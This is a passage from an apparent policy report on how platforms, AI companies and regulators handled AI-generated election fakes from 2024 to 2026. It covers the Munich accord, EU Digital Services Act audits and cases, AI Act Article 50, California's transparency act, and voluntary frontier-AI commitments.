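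The platforms' inaction is understandable, if unhelpful to voters. The video came from an identifiable political committee, Talarico really had written the words, and there was a disclosure of sorts. Removing it would have suppressed a party's advertising in a competitive race. A large label would have been a more modest response and would have let voters judge the argument for themselves.

In the other case, a 22-year-old medical student in India used AI tools to invent "Emily Hart", a conservative influencer who posted against abortion and immigration. According to Mullin's letter, which relied on an April 2026 article in *Wired*, the persona drew millions of views and thousands of subscribers before Instagram removed the account for fraudulent activity.

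Instagram was late to remove the account and cited fraud, so it was enforcing a rule against deceptive accounts that predates AI image tools. The Munich accord would not clearly have covered Hart, because she imitated no candidate or official and gave no false voting instructions. The accord came much closer to covering the Talarico video, which used a real candidate's face and voice, but that video apparently stayed up.

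A hoax in September 2026 showed the same difficulty with speed. AI-generated posts with false news about the health of Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia went viral, according to his office's *Warnock Calls Out AI Developers, Social Media Companies, After Bizarre Health Hoax* (2026). Warnock was not on the ballot that year and had time to correct the story. He asked what would happen if someone did the same to a candidate hours before an election.

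Campaigns also struggled to tell real supporters from fake ones. Aisha Wahab, a California state senator, planned to complain to the Federal Election Commission about a surge of suspicious accounts in a House race. She told KQED that campaigns "can't be cyber investigators" and that finding coordinated fake accounts was Meta's job.

### The case that moderation had gone too far

All the members of Congress behind the 2026 letters were Democrats. Warner was running for re-election when he accused the companies of failing, and every House seat was on the ballot. Most of the AI-made campaign ads that the Wesleyan Media Project counted in 2026 favoured Republicans, so stricter labelling would have helped Democrats in the short run. The outside tests support several of the Democrats' complaints, but this short-term advantage gives Republicans a reason to distrust the request.

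Conservatives had made this objection before. In 2024 Senator Ben Ray Luján and other Democrats asked 11 social media and messaging companies to put more resources into fighting false claims about how elections are run and certified. The Federalist's *Democrat Senators Demand Big Tech Censor Americans Ahead Of Election* (2024) called this a "massive censorship campaign" and objected that the senators wanted companies to suppress whatever the senators "deem" to be disinformation.

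Meta justified its 2025 changes as a way to reduce errors. Joel Kaplan, the executive who announced them, titled the announcement *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*. A less aggressive filter misses more harmful posts but removes fewer lawful ones. Kaplan, whom Newton credited with a leading role in pushing Meta to the right, left the company in October 2026.

The objection is strongest when officials ask companies to suppress claims about the officials' own conduct or a disputed vote count. It is weaker for synthetic content, because whether a recording is genuine doesn't depend on anyone's politics. Most of Warner's March measures concerned marking and identifying files, and a marked post can stay up. In October he went further and faulted the companies for not taking fakes down. A takedown rule broad enough to cover the Talarico video could also cover parody.

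Democrats also complained about excessive moderation that autumn. Six days after Warner's call with reporters, IANS's *Meta faces scrutiny over political speech* (2026) reported that Democratic senators and state attorneys general were questioning Meta over the suspension of an anti-Trump protest group's Instagram account. A company can both miss fakes and suspend legitimate accounts, yet none of Mullin's nine questions concerned wrongful removals, and none of Warner's sixteen measures gave people a way to appeal when a platform mistook their genuine video for a fake.

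## Have legal obligations worked better than pledges?

The Democrats who wrote to technology companies in 2026 could not make them answer. The European Commission can open a case against a large platform under the Digital Services Act, demand internal evidence and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The EU's disinformation code became part of the Act's system in July 2025. Legal duties to mark AI-made content began to apply in the EU and California in August 2026.

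These laws have pushed some companies to change particular features and given regulators information that the pledges did not produce. Outside tests do not yet show that election fakes have become rarer or better labelled.

### What signing the code now means

On 13 February 2025, at the signatories' request, the European Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed the code as a "code of conduct" under Article 45 of the DSA, effective 1 July. Companies still choose whether to sign and may withdraw, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. But independent auditors must now check every year whether the largest platforms and search engines have kept the commitments they accepted. The Commission also treats the code as a benchmark for compliance with Article 35 of the DSA, which requires those services to reduce the risks they create, including risks to elections.

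Breaking a commitment is not an offence in itself, but a platform that breaks one will find it harder to show that it complied with Article 35. A platform that leaves the code, as X did, must still comply with that article.

However, Article 35 requires effective measures but leaves platforms a good deal of freedom to choose them, listing prominent marking of deepfakes as one example. The Commission's March 2024 election guidelines are more specific, recommending that platforms clearly label AI-made content and enforce their own rules on it. The Commission has also run "stress tests", including one before the June 2024 European elections, in which platforms and regulators work through invented election emergencies. These exercises can expose an unclear chain of command, but they can't measure how many fakes a platform catches.

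### What the auditors check

Platforms hire and pay their own auditors. Ernst & Young audits Google, for example. Google notes that an auditor who gives less than a clean opinion should recommend fixes and a timetable for them.

Platforms do much better in Digital Services Act audits when results are counted by obligation, because one failure is enough to make an overall opinion negative. In the first round, in 2024, every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second, 19 platforms received negative overall opinions, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and only the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive one. But auditors gave positive opinions on 79% of individual obligations in the second round, up from 72%, and negative ones on 6%, down from 11%.

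KPMG (2026) concluded that outcomes were steadily improving, although content moderation and transparency reporting remained difficult. KPMG is an audit firm, so it has an interest in audits looking useful. Scores can also rise because companies learn what auditors look for. *DSA Audits*, by Taylor Annabell of Utrecht University, compared how auditors had checked eight platforms' tools for disclosing paid influencer posts, and found striking inconsistencies in what they measured and how they defined compliance. AI labels are very similar tools, so audits of them could easily have the same problem.

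The audits cover the disinformation code for the first time in the 2025–26 cycle. Companies had not published all of that cycle's reports by 1 December 2026, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), so it is too early to judge overall how well signatories kept the code. The first round may be incomplete, judging by the hate speech code, which joined the DSA system a few months earlier. Seven large platforms had signed that code, but TikTok's 2025 audit left out the code's commitments and X did not report on them one by one.

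Even a clean audit will cover only what a company agreed to do. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced signatories' first reports under Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) records that signatories published their first reports under the new status on 24 March 2026. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) follows the list of commitments that Meta filed in January 2025, when the large platforms cut theirs by almost a third. YouTube kept none of its fact-checking measures, so an audit won't cover them. TikTok declined a measure that would let accredited outside auditors check its reporting on disinformation and advertising revenue, although TikTok is still subject to the DSA audit.

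The commitment on AI does not require figures, so an auditor could also confirm that a platform has a policy without learning how often the platform applies it.

EU DisinfoLab (2026) made a broader version of this objection in July, arguing that the code never defined success or failure. The group also objected that the code has no enforcement power and noted that the EU's digital services board had not discussed the code at its latest meeting. The enforcement objection is overstated, because the Commission can fine a platform under Article 35 for the failures the code is meant to prevent, whatever happens to the code.

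An auditor's opinion needs enforcement by the Commission to be effective. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, and Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age checks.

### The missing total is still missing

The DSA also obliges the largest platforms to publish an assessment of the risks they pose. In its 2026 assessment, TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. This figure is more useful than most that companies gave under the pledges, because it has clear dates and separates TikTok's own detection from uploaders' disclosures. But Scott and Jahangir found it unclear whether the 75.7 million covered all the synthetic content on the platform, so a legal duty to report risks has left the same gap as the voluntary codes.

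Platforms write these assessments themselves, so they can also overlook risks from their own products. X accepted that AI features make it cheaper to produce fake intimate images, but mostly attributed the danger to content made elsewhere. At the time, the Commission was investigating X over sexual images made with Grok, its built-in chatbot.

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) provides better, outside evidence by comparing the same platforms before and after the code came under the DSA. Its partners collected posts about the war in Ukraine, climate, health, migration and national politics in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They then sampled 500 posts per platform in each country, giving widely viewed posts a higher chance of selection, and professional fact-checkers judged each one. They did this in spring 2025, before the change,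 and again that October.

| Platform | In the code in 2025? | False or misleading posts, spring 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Yes | About 20% | About 25% |
| YouTube | Yes | About 8.5% | About 12% |
| Facebook | Yes | Broadly the same | About 15% |
| X | No | Broadly the same | About 11% |
| Instagram | Yes | Broadly the same | About 8% |
| LinkedIn | Yes | Lowest of the six | About 1% |

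No platform clearly improved, and the two that clearly got worse were both signatories. Another measure is more favourable to the code. In the spring, accounts on X that repeatedly posted falsehoods drew about four times as much engagement per post as credible accounts of similar size, and in October they drew about ten times as much. On YouTube the ratio rose much less, from about 8.5 to 11.

This comparison is limited because October was only the fourth month of the code's new status and the auditors had not yet reported. The DSA's own duties already applied in the spring, so the study can test the effect of that change in status but not of the whole law. The study covers false content in general, and Science Feedback began counting AI-made posts only in the second round, so its finding that few of them carried a label has no earlier figure for comparison.

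The researchers also tested their legal right under the DSA to publicly available data by asking all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language, in December 2024 and again in October 2025. Only LinkedIn supplied it, although its owner, Microsoft, had the worst scores for reporting under the code. TikTok and YouTube gave access to their data interfaces, which took more work to use. For the other three platforms, the team had to rely on search functions and third-party tools.

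### TikTok after Romania's vote

The Commission's best-known election case concerns TikTok. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, until recently a fringe nationalist candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. On 6 December the constitutional court annulled the result, relying partly on intelligence findings that Russian influence operations had manipulated social media to promote him. The DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* notes that the court applied Romanian electoral law, so its ruling did not settle whether TikTok had broken EU law.

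The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok over election risks on 17 December 2024 (European Commission, *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, 2024). The case covers TikTok's rules on political advertising and paid political content, and its recommender system, in particular how coordinated or automated accounts exploit it (SCL, *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, 2024).

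The European Commission's investigation of TikTok over Romania's cancelled 2024 elections is still open. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen confirmed in January 2026 that it was continuing, and two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the slow reaction "a danger to democracy" (Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026)). On 8 October 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said officials were requesting a large amount of evidence from TikTok and that other European elections could add to it. He said the Commission had first had to analyse the documents Romania supplied, some of them classified (DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026)).

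TikTok acted before any verdict, announcing a team of 120 experts for Romania's elections and taking steps to detect and label political accounts better. In April 2025, Brussels Signal (2025) reported that the Commission's technology chief had praised TikTok's tighter controls on foreign interference, though the new measures had yet to be tested in the May re-run. The prospect of a fine may have mattered more than the fine itself would, since a decision in 2026 would come too late for voters in 2025.

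In a report under the code that same April, TikTok also wrote that it had removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians during 2024. Readers of the code's reports have to take that number on trust, but the Commission can demand the records and see how long each network operated and how many people it reached. This power is the clearest advantage of law over every pledge described so far, though the public benefits only when the Commission publishes a decision.

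The case also has little to do with AI. It would cover bots that push a genuine video up the rankings, but might not cover a convincing fake that spread without paid or coordinated help. Even a heavy fine might not change how TikTok handles synthetic election content.

### Cases that have produced results

The Commission has moved faster on narrower matters. In December 2025 it imposed its first DSA fine, €120 million on X, over advertising transparency and a verification badge that misled users. ANCOM, Romania's communications regulator, reports that X also had 90 working days to submit a plan for repairing its public ad archive and opening public data to researchers. TikTok avoided a fine by making binding commitments, including to provide fuller information in its ad archive. Neither case was about elections, but both outcomes should help researchers who need such archives to find AI-made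 political ads.

Meta also committed to give Facebook and Instagram users in the EU accessible ways to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The Commission could hold Meta to these commitments, whereas Australia's complaints committee could only expel X. The commitments cover only illegal content, however, and a faked speech by a candidate may be legal.

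The European Commission has come closest to acting on deepfakes in a preliminary finding on scam advertising, dated 3 December 2026. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it accuses the company of failing to assess specific tactics that scammers used repeatedly, including AI-made impersonations of public figures appearing to recommend investments. Investigators found millions of deceptive ads with billions of impressions in the EU. The risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments.

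Meta can still contest the finding. If it stands, the same reasoning could apply to a platform that left AI imitations of candidates out of its risk assessments. Companies also promised to assess risks under the Munich accord, but nobody outside them could inspect the assessments and judge them inadequate. The Commission has not yet brought such a case over election fakes. Its other recent finding against TikTok, on 6 November, concerned a feed that draws vulnerable users into repetitive content about sadness or body image (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

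### What Article 50 requires

The DSA applies to platforms. The makers of image, video and voice tools come under the EU's AI Act, whose Article 50 sets transparency rules. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later. It left Article 50 largely untouched, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The one important exception was for AI tools already on sale.

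| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious | Mainly makers of AI systems | From 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way | Makers of AI systems | From 2 August 2026 for new systems, and from 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Disclose deepfakes, and certain AI-written text on matters of public interest | Organisations and professionals who use AI | From 2 August 2026 |

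The dates come from EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* and from *AI Act update*, a guide by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The law firm Reed Smith notes that nobody has to retroactively mark content made before 2 August, so old fakes can lawfully keep circulating without a mark.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act makes marking compulsory, whereas the Munich accord had companies "working toward" marks "as appropriate". It also covers text, which the accord left out. The duty still applies only as far as is technically feasible, but a regulator can now dispute a company's view of what is feasible. In November 2025 the Commission began work on a voluntary code of practice on how companies can meet the marking and labelling duties.

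The article largely leaves out private individuals and platforms. A person who makes a hoax at home, for no professional purpose, is not a "deployer" under the Act and has no duty to disclose it, though a political consultant like the one behind the fake Biden call would be a deployer and have that duty. The article also does not require platforms to check uploaded files for marks or to show voters what they find.

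That second gap matters more because marking was already the stronger part of the process. When Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their upload test in September 2026, the marking duty did not yet apply to older systems, but 15 of the 17 files already carried a machine-readable mark. Compulsory marking could therefore have added few labels.

Meta's disclosure rule for realistic images took effect on the day the grace period for makers of older AI systems ended. This may not be a coincidence, but Meta's rule applies to people who post pictures, not to the makers of AI tools.

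### California's act and the chatbots

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, requires companies to attach provenance data to the images their tools generate and to offer the public free tools for detecting synthetic media. After that, Ahmed and his Brennan Center colleagues asked chatbots whether AI-made images were authentic, and the chatbots still failed to recognise them as AI-made.

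The chatbot test result is disappointing for voters, who may well ask a chatbot about a suspicious picture, but it is weak evidence of a breach. A company can offer a detection tool on a separate page without making its chatbot any better at the task. Rijsbosch and colleagues found in September that OpenAI and Google both had verification tools that could identify their own files. The chatbot test does show that a separate detector is little help to someone who doesn't know it exists.

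The act didn't stop tools from making the fakes either, since it deals with marking and detection. By October, two months after the law began to apply, Google had dropped Gemini's visible watermark. Google may have had other reasons, but a legal duty to mark files evidently did not keep the more noticeable voluntary mark in place.

California passed an amendment in 2025 that addresses the weaker step, which is how platforms handle provenance data. From January 2027, large platforms must check files for this data and show users what they find. If they comply, any mark that survives the upload would reach voters in some form. Neither the accord nor Article 50 requires this.

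### Too early to tell, or no better?

It is too early to judge Article 50. Its marking duty has applied to the existing tools only since 2 December 2026, and outsiders have not had time to test it. It is also too early to judge the audits of the disinformation code, whose first results are still coming out, or the Romanian case. A weak result from any of these would be informative in a year's time, but the lack of evidence now is not.

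Some older legal duties seem to have worked no better than pledges. Platforms have had to assess and reduce election risks since 2023, but they still publish totals for removed and labelled content without estimating how much they missed. Researchers have a legal right to public data, but three of six platforms gave Science Feedback neither a sample nor access to an interface. Misinformation did not fall measurably within four months of the code gaining legal status. That is a short trial, but it is the only one that used the same measurement before and after.

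The law worked better where the Commission could point to a specific fault, such as a defective ad archive or a reporting form that was hard to find. Failure to label could become such a fault. Anyone can upload a marked file and see whether a label appears, as Indicator and Rijsbosch and colleagues did. The Commission has not announced a test of this kind, but it could run one during an election campaign with thousands of files instead of 17.

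## Did the pledges cause the changes that occurred?

A pledge causes a change only if the company would otherwise have acted differently or later. A company can keep a promise by doing what it had already planned, as Meta could with its AI labels. Uploading thousands of marked files would show whether a platform labels them, but not why it started labelling them.

There is little evidence that the Munich accord caused the changes. Companies had announced most of the main measures before they signed, and signatories did not consistently do better than non-signatories. These comparisons are too crude to rule out a modest effect, but they suggest there was no large one.

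### What a good test would need

To isolate the accord's effect, a researcher would need to measure signatories and non-signatories in the same way before and after the signing. In an invented example, signatories' tools produce election fakes in 40% of attempts before the signing and 25% a year later, while other companies' tools go from 60% to 50%. The signatories improved by 15 points, but the others improved by 10 without signing, so the accord could explain only the remaining 5.

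The two groups were 25 points apart in the later year (25% against 50%), but 20 points of that gap existed before anybody signed the accord. Crediting the accord with the other 5 points assumes that both groups would have changed equally without it. Companies with safety teams and reputations to protect were probably keener to sign, and they might have improved faster anyway.

None of the tests described so far has all three parts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate compared signatories with a non-signatory in early 2024, but only once. Greene and colleagues sent the same requests for 18 weeks, starting almost six months after the signing. The Brennan Center ran both of its rounds in 2026, after the accord's steps had lapsed.

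### What companies had announced before they signed

The accord can't have caused a measure that a company announced before 16 February 2024, even if the measure took effect later.

| In effect from | Measure | Announced before the accord? |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Adobe starts the initiative behind Content Credentials | Yes |
| January 2020 | Facebook says it will remove misleading synthetic video | Yes |
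| February 2020 | Twitter, now X, says it will remove or put warnings on harmful synthetic media | Yes |
| By May 2023 | TikTok requires users to label realistic AI content | Yes |
| November 2023 | Google requires election advertisers in the EU to disclose synthetic content | Yes |
| Start of 2024 | Meta requires political advertisers to disclose AI use | Yes, in November 2023 |
| January 2024 | OpenAI says DALL·E will decline requests for real people | Yes |
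| 1 March 2024 | Stability AI explicitly bans creating disinformation | No |
| Mid-March 2024 | YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic synthetic content | Yes, in November 2023 |
| May 2024 | Meta labels images that carry industry-standard marks | Yes, in early February 2024 |
| 9 May 2024 | TikTok starts reading Content Credentials | No |

Nine of the 11 changes came before the pledges. The two oldest platform rules date from the previous presidential race (Meneses, 2021, *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*).

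These dates may understate the accord's influence a little. The companies negotiated the text before they published it, so the talks could have influenced a plan that Meta announced in early February. Some signatories' earlier pledges to the White House may also have prompted some of the measures. A public promise may also have kept some companies on schedule in carrying out what they had announced, but only internal records could show whether it did.

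The accord is most likely to have had a direct effect at Stability AI and TikTok. Stability changed its policy two weeks after signing the accord, but this was also days before the Center for Countering Digital Hate published its unflattering test, and the new ban had little visible effect on Stability's tool for months. TikTok cited the accord when it announced that it would read Content Credentials, but the announcement also came a month before a European election for which the Commission had recommended clear AI labels.

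### Companies that did not sign

Midjourney is the obvious comparison because it was popular and did not sign the accord. It failed in 65% of the early 2024 test runs, against 33% for the three signatories' tools combined. The Center for Countering Digital Hate published those results less than three weeks after the signing, so the gap almost certainly reflects differences that already existed. Midjourney's own rules already banned images made to influence an election, and the company told Reuters that updates for the US vote were coming soon, according to Techyes. Midjourney therefore had a policy and planned updates without signing the accord, but it enforced the policy poorly.

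The Princeton tests of autumn 2024 give weaker evidence that signing made a difference. StarryAI, which never signed, blocked no requests, and Stability AI, which signed, blocked less than 1% until late October, so the two services performed almost identically for most of the campaign. OpenAI did much better by rewriting requests, but a month before the Munich accord it had already promised to keep real people out of DALL·E's pictures, so the accord may not explain its result.

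Pinterest did not sign the accord, yet it labelled the largest share of images in Indicator's 2025 audit and tied for first in the March 2026 audit. Instagram, whose owner signed, came last in March 2026 but had overtaken the other tested platforms by September 2026, nearly two years after the accord lapsed.

In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran one detector over 187,778 image posts from the days around Canada's April 2025 vote, covering one signatory (X) and two non-signatories (Reddit and Bluesky). It flagged 7.9% of the images on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky. Right-leaning accounts shared more AI images, and X has more of these accounts than Bluesky, but users' politics cannot explain the whole gap, because even among left-leaning accounts the rate was 6.5% on X and 2.0% on Bluesky.

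X also seems to have made no special effort to remove the images. Six months later, 13.8% of the posts with AI images had disappeared, compared with 13.0% of the others.

This still doesn't test the accord, which had expired four months before the vote. Many of the flagged images were jokes, illustrations or edited logos that the accord would not have covered. A platform's share of AI images also depends on who uses it and what tools it offers, and X has a built-in image generator. The Reddit sample had only 1,440 posts.

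All these comparisons are limited by how few non-signatories anyone has tested. Midjourney, StarryAI and Pinterest differ from the signatories in size, product and audience, and any of those differences could matter more than whether a company signed.

### X and the other signatories

If signing had changed behaviour much, companies that made the same promise should have become more alike, but they still differed. The Brennan Center's ratings of their reports ranged from eight commitments met to none. In the upload tests of September 2026, labelling rates for the same kinds of file ranged from 41% to 82% across the four platforms, all owned by signatories.

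X is the most informative case because it had cut its moderation teams before signing and had few plans for AI content. Google and OpenAI could report work already in progress, but X had to start something new, so if the pledge changed what companies did, the effect should have been clearest there. Four months after signing, X was still "exploring" ways to detect AI content, and it introduced AI labels long after the accord's term had ended.

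Meanwhile, many AI-generated images were circulating on X. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, examined posts about the US election from July to September 2024 and classified about 12% of the images as AI-generated. About 10% of the users who spread such images accounted for 80% of them. The most influential spreaders were more likely than others to pay for X's premium subscription. A company trying to detect deceptive images could have started with those accounts.

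The 12% figure is probably too high. Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify AI-generated pictures, and tested its accuracy on a set in which half the pictures were AI-generated. Most pictures on X were genuine, so even a low rate of false positives can inflate the estimate. If the model caught 96% of AI images and wrongly flagged 4% of real ones, the true share would be about 9%. The researchers also counted all AI images, but the accord covered only deceptive ones.

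### What happened when the pressure fell

Companies had reasons besides the pledges to act in early 2024. They expected new laws, reporters were watching them, and politicians were writing to them. Their commercial interests could also make safeguards attractive or inconvenient. The New Republic remarked at the time that Silicon Valley, which usually resists regulation, seemed eager to make commitments about the election.

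Each explanation predicts something different about the period after the 2024 vote.

| Possible main cause | What should have happened next | What did happen |
|---|---|---|
| The accord | Signatories relax once its steps lapse | Some did, but YouTube, Instagram and X labelled more |
| Expected regulation | Companies keep what coming laws require and drop other measures | Gemini kept its invisible watermark and lost the visible one |
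| Press attention | Safeguards tighten before a vote and loosen after it | Stability AI's blocking rose and fell this way |
| Product strategy | Rules give way when they make a new product less appealing | OpenAI and Google let their image tools depict more public figures in 2025 |
| Political pressure | Companies adjust to whoever holds power | Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end US fact-checking |

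The timing of Stability AI's blocking is the clearest evidence against the accord as a cause. The company's commitments ran until the end of December 2024, but its surge in blocking ended about two weeks after the presidential vote. Stopping then makes sense if the company was worried about election-day headlines, but not if it was acting on the accord.

Expected regulation is a particularly good explanation for the marking of files. *Not the AI election* (Tuquero, 2024), published by the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact, reported that 16 US states had passed laws on AI in campaigns by the end of 2024. A year later, 26 had laws on political deepfakes, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). The EU and California were also about to require machine-readable marks. Google removed the mark that voters could see and kept the machine-readable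 kind. Expected regulation could also explain why Meta dropped fact-checkers in the United States but not in Europe, although politics could explain that too.

Federal law gave companies much less reason to act. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported that the Trump administration opposed almost any regulation of AI. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Route Fifty that the companies' political incentives to act were "not strong right now". If federal pressure had been the main cause of the changes, safeguards should have declined generally in 2025 and 2026, but they did not.

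OpenAI's record shows how the explanations can combine. In early 2024 its tool blocked fakes of candidates more reliably than fakes about voting, and by October 2026 the pattern seems to have reversed. ChatGPT turned scenes of election fraud into cartoons, while NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the company's new image generator illustrated false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of tests. The two sets of tests used different requests, so they don't measure a trend. Still, banning images of real people would make a general image tool much less useful, while a rule about ballot fraud would lose the company almost no business.

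OpenAI introduced the cartoon rule when no accord was in force. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes the change, along with live vote counts from the Associated Press and voting information compiled with election officials. Outside criticism may have helped. On 18 September, *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026) publicised the failures of six AI models, and ChatGPT was much stricter when retested in October. The approach of the midterms could explain the timing equally well.

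These causes also overlap. Fear of legislation may have been one reason for the accord, in which case the accord would be part of how that fear led to the safeguards rather than a separate cause. The record fits expected regulation and product strategy better than it fits the accord, but the decisions of five or six companies are too few to estimate how much each cause contributed.

### Does a quiet 2024 show that the pledges worked?

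Harmful fakes were rarer in 2024 than many had feared, and some experts partly credit the safeguards. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University researcher who helps maintain a database of political deepfakes, told Tuquero that detection, public awareness and bans had all mattered. Meta and OpenAI each reported refusing hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of the candidates. Meta also said that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. That percentage depends on what fact-checkers chose to examine and could identify as AI-made.

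A fake does harm only if somebody wants to make it, a tool produces it, a platform or phone line carries it, and voters see and believe it. The accord mainly covered the tools and the platforms. If few people try to deceive voters with AI, or few voters believe the fakes, harm stays low no matter how badly the companies behave. Serious harm could also occur despite full compliance, because a recording can spread by email or telephone.

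Research on 2024 suggests that demand for deceptive AI was low. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in a database kept by *Wired*. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78. For each of the other 39, they estimated that a hoaxer could have made something similar without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cited a News Literacy Project count in which crude edits made without AI were seven times as common as AI fakes in misinformation about the US election.

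Much of the AI material that circulated was not meant to look real. Merica and Swenson (2024), in *Many political AI deepfakes are totally cartoonish*, described pictures of Trump riding a cat and Harris in communist dress, which candidates' supporters and sometimes the candidates themselves shared. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, found that deceptive fakes were only a fraction of the political deepfakes online, even during elections. Cartoonish memes can spread a lie even if nobody mistakes them for photographs. Trump's allies used them to promote the false story that Haitian migrants in Ohio were eating pets.

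People who wanted to deceive had other methods. Tuquero reported that a Russian operation hired an actor for a video that falsely accused Harris of a hit-and-run. A filter on an image generator can't stop a video like that, and the low number of AI fakes does not mean that voters saw fewer lies.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, give a more general reason for doubting that AI fakes could have changed much. They argue that attention is limited and that people mostly seek out claims that suit what they already believe. They cite a review of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections, which estimated the average effect on how people voted at zero. This research concerns ordinary persuasion, so it is less reassuring about a fake that gives voters the wrong polling date, and it does not cover damage to trust in elections.

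Malicious deepfakes played almost no part in the 2020 election, when there was no accord, so they could play little part in an election without the Munich pledges. Meneses attributed their small role to platform rules, new state laws, public awareness and the difficulty of using the technology. The comparison with 2024 isn't exact, because by then that difficulty had mostly disappeared.

A shortage of tools is unlikely to be the main reason there were so few fakes, because anyone determined to make one had the means throughout the accord's term. The tools in the early 2024 test failed to block requests in 41% of runs, and two of the three services in the Princeton study accepted nearly every request until the last weeks of the campaign. Some people surely gave up after a refusal, but nobody knows how many.

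Campaigns' fear of a voter backlash may have mattered more than the pledges. Harper told Route Fifty that the main restraint on campaigns in 2024 was their belief that voters would punish candidates who used deepfakes, and that this belief was now "crumbling". The advertising figures fit his account. The Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 AI ads worth more than $137 million by October 2026, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The rise followed the accord's expiry, but the accord never stopped campaigns from making such ads, and most of the companies' own disclosure rules for political ads remained.

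Low average harm also hides the cases that matter most. In Canada, politically harmful AI images drew only 0.1% of all views on X, but realistic fabricated pictures attracted more views than most other political fakes. Livernoche and colleagues concluded that the danger came from a few believable fabrications rather than the volume of fakes. One believable fabrication in the last two days of a close race could matter more than thousands of memes, and a national average would not predict its effect.

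### The best case for the accord

The strongest argument that the accord mattered is that it helped companies coordinate. A company gains little from marking its AI images if no platform reads the marks, and a platform gains little from building a tool to read them if few images are marked, so each has a reason to wait for the other. Even without penalties, a joint public promise can make it easier to believe that the others will act.

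Some evidence supports the claim that the pledges caused changes. In the months after companies signed the accord, TikTok and Meta began to read marks that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others had said they would attach. The companies had started on the shared standard years earlier, so the accord could at most have sped up its adoption. Adoption was still incomplete in March 2026, when some platforms missed other companies' marks.

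The accord also brought the companies into contact with one another. The Munich Security Conference coordinates the signatories and arranged meetings for them in Rio de Janeiro and Munich. These contacts may have helped engineers and policy staff in ways that never became public. But in August 2024 Warner complained that the companies still had no robust system for sharing information about fakes.

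The accord's clearest effect was on what outsiders could learn. Because the companies had signed a text, Warner could ask all of them about the same promises, and most replied. The Brennan Center could then compare 27 companies step by step. X admitted in its reply that it was still exploring how to detect AI content, which it might never have had to put in writing without the accord.

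## What do the election pledges teach about voluntary AI safety commitments?

Many of the companies that signed the Munich accord have also promised to guard against more severe dangers from "frontier" models, the most capable ones at any given time. These dangers include models that help someone build a weapon or that break into computer systems on their own. The safety commitments are also voluntary and mostly leave companies to describe their own compliance. Outsiders have tested companies' conduct on election fakes far more often than their conduct on frontier safety, so the election record can help show which features of a safety pledge are worth having. The comparison has limits, because anyone can test Instagram by uploading a fake video, while very few people have the access needed to check what happens inside an AI laboratory.

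### Promises made in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple joined in July 2024.

The companies pledged to have both their own staff and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, and to share what they learned about risks. They also pledged to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and to reward people who reported flaws. They would mark AI-made audio and pictures, publish their models' abilities and limits, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer detection.

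At first these promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company that stayed slightly behind its rivals might never have built a model they covered. The September version closed that gap by using each company's own best model as the point of comparison. In July, the Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Miller noted another gap. Some promises called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

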